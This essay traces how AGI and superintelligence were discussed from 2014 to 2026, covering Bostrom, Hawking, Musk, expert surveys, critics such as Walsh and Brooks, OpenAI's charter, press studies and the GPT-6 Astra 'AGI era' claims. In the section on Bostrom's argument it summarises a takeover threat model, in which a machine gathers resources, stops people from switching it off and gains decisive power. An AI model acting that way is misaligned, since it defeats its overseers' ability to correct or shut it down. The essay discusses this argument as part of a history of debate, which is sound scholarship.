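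The claim that a machine thinks is also weaker than the claim that it is generally intelligent. McDermott, who expected no breakthroughs, was willing to say that Deep Blue thought about chess. He compared denying this to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. A machine could think in this sense about chess and nothing else. Many reports made this limit obvious. Schaeffer and Plaat mention that David Letterman and Jay Leno joked about Deep Blue's inability to jump a fence or go on a date. Twenty years later, Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* quoted Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, saying that computers were still "quite poor at other kinds of decision making".

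News coverage can also exaggerate AI more subtly, without describing a thinking machine. *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2020) argues that British news outlets, through their choice of sources and comparisons, created an expectation of "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that together can solve nearly any problem. One article might accurately describe a narrow product, such as a program that reads scans. But if other articles present AI as the answer to renewable energy and coffee delivery, and all of them simply call it "AI", readers may start to imagine a single, very capable technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) connects this expectation with coverage that overestimates the technology and neglects its costs and risks.

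The argument rests on close reading rather than counting, so it can't establish how common the pattern was or whether readers interpreted the coverage that way. It does describe how a newspaper could report only on narrow systems and still leave readers expecting something close to a general one. Those readers would have learned very little about the people trying to build a general system.

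## Superintelligence in the headlines and researchers' objections, 2014 to 2022

From 2014, the news regularly covered the possibility of machines far more intelligent than people. Reporters mostly used the terms "superintelligence" or "AI", and the people they quoted most were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Some AI researchers wrote that the coverage was absurd.

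### Why Bostrom dropped the word "singularity"

The philosopher, Nick Bostrom of Oxford, complained in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses and that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopianism. Most of this had nothing to do with his argument, so he dropped the word and wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence. He printed graphs of economic growth and cited Robin Hanson's doubling times, but told readers that his case didn't depend on extending such curves. He left out Kurzweil's charts but kept Good's argument, which he quoted with its proviso that the machine be docile.

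Like Bostrom, the novelist Ramez Naam was tired of the word "singularity." In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he accepted that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, though much further off than enthusiasts believed. But he disliked calling their arrival by a term that means dividing by zero.

Bostrom's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than people, and there are several plausible routes to this, including AI and brain simulation.
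2. The step from human level to far beyond it will probably be quick.
3. The first superintelligence could therefore gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to overrule everyone else.
4. A very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, because intelligence doesn't bring kindness with it.
5. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
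6. Unless its designers have worked out beforehand how to give it suitable goals, the likely result is a catastrophe.

The second step matters most. If machines took decades to get from human level to superintelligence, people could find and correct their mistakes along the way, and no single machine would be likely to get so far ahead.

Bostrom was more cautious about dates than his reputation suggests. He thought the experts he and Müller surveyed had put too little probability on human-level AI arriving after 2075 or even 2100. He differed from them mainly in expecting a shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

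The book became a bestseller. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a critical essay, credits Bostrom rather than Kurzweil with making the subject respectable. Bostrom's Oxford post and university press publisher presumably helped, as did the fact that he didn't promise eternal life. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces his ideas to the transhumanist movement, which expected a Singularity and which he had joined two decades earlier, so his book differed from earlier writing on the Singularity more in its vocabulary than in the source of its ideas. His clearer vocabulary didn't entirely catch on. Ten years later, Quillette (2024) gave "singularity", "strong AI" and AGI as other names for superintelligence.

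### Hawking and Musk

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in the *Independent* that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history. In August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

Musk and Hawking gave their most famous warnings later that year, both in answer to questions. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that an audience member asked Musk about AI while he was speaking at an MIT aerospace event on 24 October. He guessed that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said that developing it was like "summoning the demon", a phrase Kedmey (2014) quoted in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. On 2 December the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech software, which contained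 some simple AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his answer that full AI could end the human race, because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and people, limited by slow evolution, couldn't compete.

Hawking's answer summarized Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in two sentences. The idea had circulated for fifty years without getting this much attention, and it did so now mainly because Hawking said it. His fame and a frightening quotation were enough for a news story, even without an event or machine to report on. Neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, though Musk had some inside knowledge as an early investor in DeepMind. The BBC also included a dissenting view from the chatbot designer Rollo Carpenter, who expected full AI within a few decades but thought people would stay in charge of it for a decently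 long time.

That November, Musk commented on the website Edge that the risk of something seriously dangerous happening was within five years, or ten at most. He soon deleted the comment.

### The open letter and the Terminator

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter after a private conference in Puerto Rico. The letter is short and mild. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and it recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". An attached document listed possible projects under four headings:

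- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly.
- Validity asks whether a correctly built system does what people actually wanted.
- Security covers protection against attackers.
- Control covers how people can correct a system after they find that something is wrong with it.

The document also discussed longer-term questions, including an intelligence explosion, and quoted the 2009 AAAI panel's call for similar research. Several thousand people eventually signed the letter, including Hawking and Musk, but also Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

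CNET, a technology news site, presented the letter as an attempt to protect mankind from machines. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) had already compared Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer becomes conscious and tries to exterminate people, and the BBC had used the subheading "Rise of the robots" in its own report. Musk shares the blame for the comparison, since he had brought up *Terminator* himself in a television interview that June.

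The comparison misrepresents Bostrom's argument, because the machine in the films hates people and his argument doesn't require hatred. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) explained that the worry was about AI harming humanity as a side effect, not about it "waking up" hostile. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, likewise concluded that the risks come from indifference rather than malice.

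Bostrom's book gives a small real example of this. On 6 May 2010 a fund used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts, at a pace that depended on trading volume. The designers assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. But high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster and prices fell further. At the lowest point, the market had lost about a trillion dollars in value. An automatic safeguard then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. As Bostrom says, the programs weren't at all intelligent, but one of them did great damage by following a sensible-looking instruction after the assumption behind it had failed.

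Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known joke about these fears in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng thought the problem was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it, while Russell thought the work might take as long as building the machines.

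### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought reporters were listening to the wrong people, so he decided to ask the right ones. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for researchers with long records of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the percentages, from which the number of people follows:

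| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Other outlets repeated the total. BioEdge, for example, reported that 92% of the experts held this view.

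Russell was one of the 54 people who had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and he was annoyed to be counted in a majority presented as reassuring. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most cited researchers who replied to them saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also denied that Bostrom's argument depended on human-level AI arriving soon, since he had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change.

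Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, because the Fellows' estimates of when superintelligence would arrive don't show whether they thought it dangerous. The poll also didn't record how confident they were, so a Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and one who saw a 0.1% chance would probably have ticked the same box. But the evidence on the other side was thin as well, since only 29 of the most cited authors had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey. Dafoe and Russell's suggestion that the headline could equally have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable" overstates the poll's result in the other direction, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

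In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't respond to the criticism that he had asked the wrong question.

Katja Grace and colleagues were already running a better survey in 2016. They got answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. Almost half wanted society to prioritize reducing AI's risks more, and about one in eight wanted it to do so less. Most researchers evidently expected things to go well, but Etzioni's headline still misrepresented their views.

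### Walsh's case against a runaway

The objections that most directly addressed Good's argument appeared in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a short paper by Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. Walsh predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and said many of his colleagues did too. He doubted only that machines would then redesign themselves so effectively that their intelligence grew exponentially. He therefore disagreed with Bostrom mainly about what would happen after superhuman machines arrived, rather than when they would arrive.

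Walsh gave six arguments. Two were familiar: a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, and each round of improvement may bring a smaller gain than the last. A third was that intelligence may have limits, as many things in nature do, though he granted there is no reason to think people are close to those limits.

Fourth, Walsh objected to the assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point. He argued that nothing obvious makes it one on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Believers answer that people are the only animals able to design an intelligent machine. Walsh replied that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that can start the runaway. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that reaching human-level intelligence may open unprecedented opportunities for fast development. This seems right if "human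 level" means being able to do an AI researcher's job, but it doesn't settle how fast that development would be.

Walsh considered his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. He distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving at it. Speech recognisers had become much better through deep learning, but they had not improved deep learning itself. People had done that, slowly and with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general.

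This was accurate in 2016, but designing a learning algorithm is also a task, and Good's argument requires only that machines learn to do that task well. METR's assessment of Anthropic indicated that machines were helping with it by 2026. Walsh's distinction is still valid, but the evidence he gave for it is out of date. It remains unclear whether the machines' help will compound into runaway improvement.

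The sixth argument comes from the theory of computation. Some problems require so much more work as they get larger that even exponential improvement in computers hardly helps. Suppose a computer finds the shortest route through 20 towns by checking every possible order. Adding one town multiplies the work by 21, so if computers double in speed every two years, it takes almost nine years before they can solve the larger problem in the same time. The next town takes slightly longer. Walsh admitted that practical programs avoid this by accepting good answers instead of perfect ones, though he thought there were limits to that too. The same limits apply to people, so the argument can't show that machines will stay anywhere near the human level.

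Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that he had made similar objections a year before Walsh, but that after weighing them against the opposing evidence he leaned towards expecting a singularity. Both sides had considered nearly the same points, and further debate didn't lead researchers to agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yampolskiy put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while LeCun put it at effectively zero.

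### Brooks's seven errors

Rodney Brooks, who had told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that any singularity would be gradual, criticised how people make forecasts. MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) sets out his list:

1. People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.
2. They treat a future technology as magic. Nobody knows what AGI would be like, so its supporters can credit it with unlimited power, and no one can refute them.
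3. They see a machine perform one task and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same.
4. They are misled by words like "learn", which cover very different things in people and machines.
5. They expect exponential growth to continue. The iPod's memory grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that pace it would have reached about 160,000 by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because nobody needed more room for music.
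6. They imagine superintelligence arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged, as in a Hollywood film, when less capable machines would have come first and given people time to adapt.
7. They forget how slowly people replace equipment. New factories were still using a type of controller introduced in 1968.

Brooks said that AGI had always been his motivation, but that nobody knew how to build it or even whether it could exist.

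Most of these are good warnings about careless forecasts, and the third also explains how newspapers could describe a Go program as if it were a mind. They work less well against Bostrom, who gave no early date and didn't rely on exponential curves, though the sixth does apply to him because his argument depends on a fast transition. Brooks's example for the third error is out of date. He said that a program able to label a photo "people playing Frisbee in the park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. That was true of the programs of 2017, but within about six years, language models that accept pictures could answer such questions easily.

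### Two official reports

In September 2016 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which Horvitz had started as a successor to the AAAI panel, published its first report. Researchers led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, from transport and health care to policing. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, and they thought such machines were unlikely in the near future. They advised against regulating AI as a single thing, because it has no clear definition and its risks differ by use. They wanted governments to hire more people who understood AI and to pay for research on fairness, privacy and security.

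The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* the following month. The report agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund long-term research.

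That approach is sensible if a government has decades to prepare, but it fails if controlling a superintelligence is a very different problem from present ones, or if general AI comes early. The White House report partly addressed the possibility of early arrival by recommending that officials watch for milestones, at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one.

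### AGI becomes a company's goal

While officials were predicting that general AI was decades away, a few companies had begun to spend heavily on it. Google had owned DeepMind since January 2014. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, was working on general AI there with Google's resources.

OpenAI followed in December 2015. Its founders included Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a member of the Toronto team that had won the 2012 image recognition contest. They set it up as a non-profit laboratory and announced that backers had pledged $1 billion, though only about $130 million of this arrived as donations. Fear was part of the motive. Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Musk didn't want Google to control the technology alone.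 They reasoned that if someone was going to build it, careful people should be among the first. The warnings of 2014 therefore led fairly directly to another well-funded attempt to build superhuman machine intelligence.

OpenAI's founding announcement used the older phrase "human-level AI". Its April 2018 charter used "AGI", defined as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The definition resembles Nilsson's employment test but sets a higher standard. It is based on work rather than conversation or consciousness, and "highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to direct each step. But the charter doesn't specify which jobs count, how to weight them, or who decides whether a system qualifies.

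In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Seven years earlier, the AGI conference at Oxford had drawn about a hundred people.

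### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014: programs might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading player, in 2016 and the top-ranked player in 2017 |
| Musk, 2014: something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | Nothing on the scale he feared by 2024 |
| Etzioni's poll, 2016: 92.5% expected no superintelligence within 25 years | Open until 2041 |
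| White House, 2016: no general AI for at least decades | In dispute after one decade; OpenAI's president has announced the "AGI era" |
| Walsh, 2016: superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, without a runaway | Open, though AI now speeds up AI research |
| Brooks, 2018: the next big thing after deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Very likely right |

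Brooks has scored his own predictions every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he is generous to the other side on driverless taxis, accepting services in which staff can instruct a car remotely. He still sees no way for Waymo, the leading operator, to go from the ten cities it planned for 2026 to fifty in 2027. He was also right that home robots would be slow to arrive. He was partly lucky on language models, and he says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he had no idea what the next big thing would be. He gives himself a little too much credit, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning on a larger scale.

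Etzioni was too cautious in predicting progress on language and too optimistic about self-driving cars. In 2016 no entrant in his institute's contest scored above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. Three years later the institute's program Aristo scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams. He also told Inverse that in 25 years people would drive only as a hobby, which would require much faster progress than self-driving taxi companies have made so far. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, in 2020 he listed signs that would warn of approaching AGI, among them fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and simple tests of common sense. One such test asks what "it" refers to in a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs were already getting about 90% right on a standard set of these questions by then.

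Bostrom foresaw the importance of language better than most. He thought that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would be very close to general intelligence. But he expected one project to make a sudden leap. Instead, several competing companies released a series of commercial products, which is closer to what Brooks had pictured. Bostrom had also discussed building a superintelligence as an "oracle", which only answers questions, partly to keep it safe. Quillette classes ChatGPT as an oracle, and notes that within a year OpenAI had let users connect versions of it to other software so that those versions could take actions.

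Most researchers didn't foresee the change, even shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the group repeated the question in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, the date had moved by about one year, to 2060.

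## How AGI became an ordinary word in business, politics and news, 2022 to 2026

A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, researchers told Grace and colleagues that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. The model behind ChatGPT was only modestly better than ones programmers had been using for some time. But ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and answered in ordinary sentences, so people who had never read a paper on AI could try a broadly capable system.

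General intelligence research had struggled to get into the newspapers, partly because it had nothing to demonstrate. Now a reporter could ask one program for a sonnet, a recipe and some computer code, and print the results. Companies' launches and upgrades gave reporters dated events to cover, and new models came with exam scores that fitted in a headline.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023. A team at Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, had tested an early version and published a long paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". In one test, they asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. The New York Times reported the paper under the headline "Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning", and Xian and colleagues list the article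 among their samples. Outsiders couldn't check whether GPT-4's training text had included similar puzzles, but a surprising result from a famous company made a good news story about general intelligence.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but the leading laboratories did not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The sentence didn't mention AGI, and the letter mentioned it only when citing a statement by OpenAI.

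Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warnings while proposing international measures on AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warnings as the common view of experts, when experts disagreed deeply, including over whether AGI was coming.

### What the press wrote about

Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. A program grouped the articles by wording, and the researchers assigned each group to one of ten topics. The largest topic was technology development at companies, with 4,798 articles. Regulation and security had 4,031, business uses 3,177 and education 2,710. None of the ten topics was AGI, but each article could have only one topic, so a report on a product launch that quoted a chief executive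 on AGI would count as technology development.

Articles about company technology peaked in the weeks beginning 12 and 19 February 2023. Xian and colleagues suggest that the cause was Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard on 6 February and Microsoft's launch of a new Bing search engine the next day. The timing fits at least as well with a conversation that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published on 16 February, in which Bing's chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

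The researchers rated 66% of the articles neutral in tone and 28% positive, leaving about 6% negative. But the collection includes 3,076 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, compared with 128 articles from the New York Times. Some of the optimism therefore came from companies writing about themselves. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American daily newspapers, found a mostly cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

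Existential risk is the closest topic to AGI whose coverage anyone has counted across many countries. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to classify those effects.

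| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

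The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Both figures are rough. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 examples, its average score was only 0.60, where 1 is perfect, although they kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples. Paywalls and dead links also forced them to leave out most of the articles they wanted.

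The same team studied six countries in more detail in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They found that about 20% of the American articles on AI's harms discussed safety failures and limitations. This category combines very different complaints, so the 20% doesn't measure concern about superintelligence. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and losing control of civilisation.

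### Narrow AI, general AI or simply more AI?

Total coverage of AI grew. Allaham and colleagues cite five studies that found a sharp increase, though four of them appeared before ChatGPT and so describe earlier growth. When total coverage grows, a subject can gain thousands of articles even if its share of AI coverage stays the same. If newspapers print ten times as much about AI and 3% of it still concerns existential risk, the number of articles about existential risk also increases tenfold.

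General-purpose chatbots replaced chess and Go programs as the systems reporters wrote about, and they received a much larger share of the coverage. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study by the commercial media-monitoring firm Carma, examined 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets. ChatGPT featured in 36% of them, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 19% and Google's Gemini in 11%. In the articles that Nguyen and Hekman sorted from the decade before, chess and Go together accounted for about 3%. The two studies used different samples and counting methods, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

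Between 2022 and 2026, the press moved from covering narrow AI systems to covering general ones, but it paid fairly little attention to whether these were AGI, at least until late in the period. Most articles about ChatGPT were about schools, offices, share prices or new rules. Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), which covers 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, gives the main theme of those six months as a shift from "productivity tool" to "strategic infrastructure".

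The word "AGI" probably spread through the people reporters quoted. In Carma's 2025 sample, Altman received 33% of the attention given to AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia 13% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 4%. Altman's company had AGI in its charter, and he used the term when he talked about its plans.

### How the meaning slipped

The researchers who adopted the term "AGI" in the 2000s mainly used it to mean a machine that could learn and reason about unfamiliar things as broadly as a person. They expected such a machine to go on to surpass people. Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and he and his colleagues used a separate term, "artificial superintelligence", for what lay beyond it. OpenAI changed the test to economic performance in its charter.

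In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, by then at Stanford, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI had already arrived. They pointed out that the leading language models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn new tasks from instructions. They compared these models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but is still considered the first general-purpose electronic computer.

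The comparison with ENIAC works well if "general" describes a kind of machine, since ENIAC could in principle run any program that fitted in its memory, and later computers mostly did the same things faster. It works less well if AGI is supposed to replace a person's judgement, because somebody still has to check a model that answers questions on every subject but is wrong a fifth of the time. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raised a different objection, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better from it, whereas present models need vast amounts of data from the internet.

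These definitions give different verdicts on the same machines:

| Definition | What a system must do | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's community | Learn and reason about unfamiliar things as broadly as a person | No | No, in Goertzel's view |
| OpenAI's charter | Work with great autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | No | Nobody has shown it |
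| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of topics and tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Bach | Learn better than people from much less material | No | No |

"AGI" took on another meaning in contracts. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use, so the companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved it. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that they had defined it as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that definition through advertising profits alone. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

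Executives often made little distinction between AGI and related terms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman describes OpenAI's aim as building "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". Goertzel's community had treated these as separate stages, and Bostrom considered the step from AGI to superintelligence the most dangerous.

Musser points out that people used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after each advance, but the leading laboratories have lately been trying to erase it. A company that has promised investors AGI has an obvious reason to do this, since it gains nothing from a definition that keeps getting harder to meet.

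### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, according to a report, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler summarised this answer as "yes-ish" in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, which quotes the report.

Brockman explained his thinking at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". The interviewer asked whether a model needs to keep learning after training, instead of just writing notes to itself. Brockman considered this a detail. He cared about whether the system behaves as people would expect of a real AI, by learning from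 its users and adapting to their needs. He said notes in a scratchpad had worked far better than anyone at the company expected.

This position is reasonable, since people don't usually ask how a colleague's memory works before calling the colleague intelligent. But it depends on how well the notes substitute for memory. An employee who had to reread a diary every morning might manage for a week but be unable to do the work after a year, when the diary was ten thousand pages long.

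The interviewer remarked on how matter-of-fact the announcement was, with its long list of practical uses, and Brockman said that OpenAI thinks carefully about whether to present its models as people or as tools. Drawing on 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies this as one of three main disputes over AI, along with how to build it and how fast to proceed. One side sees AI as a passive tool, and the other sees something like a digital mind. OpenAI was now suggesting that AGI had arrived while marketing it as a tool, a combination that few people in 2006 would have predicted.

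A few days later, Huang went further and declared in a post on X that "AGI has arrived". He also mentioned the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained Astra, as Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) puts the number of chips at more than 100,000, with another 400,000 on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents, and its headline suggests a commercial motive.

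### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which grew out of Goertzel's conferences, published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

The most relevant result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and then plan. Frontier models had scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up used for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on a set-up adapted to preserve its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

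The difference between the two scores supports Brockman's view that it doesn't matter where a system keeps its memories, since Astra solved practically everything when the software around it preserved its train of thought. But remembering a game's rules for an hour is much easier than learning a job over several months. ARC Prize also warns that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

OpenAI's own results for Astra were uneven. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves work at a command line, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of routine automation. Under the charter's definition, the weaker scores are more important, because economically valuable work includes far more routine work than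 research mathematics.

Several older tests proposed for AGI don't suit a language model at all. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that people chatting with a person and GPT-4.5 at the same time picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Hardly anyone took this as the arrival of AGI, though many people would have fifty years earlier.

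The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, replied to Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. They include following the plot of a new film, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. This is a better standard than any single benchmark because the tasks are so different and two people who disagree about AI chose them in advance. It is also very demanding, since most people have general intelligence but can't write a prizewinning book.

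Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It said that a more capable internal model had found the proof and that Astra had helped put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society warned against crediting one system with the achievements of several. That warning is correct for claims about Astra, but less helpful for judging whether OpenAI had AGI internally.

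Goertzel wasn't convinced. He told Musser that Astra only did things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The second complaint is more serious, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, but faster, would qualify as AGI under almost every definition, including his own.

### What researchers expected

Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and got answers from 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast now gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date was thirteen years earlier than in the second survey, though it had hardly changed between the first two. The researchers hadn't learned much new theory in the meantime, but had mostly seen what language models could do.

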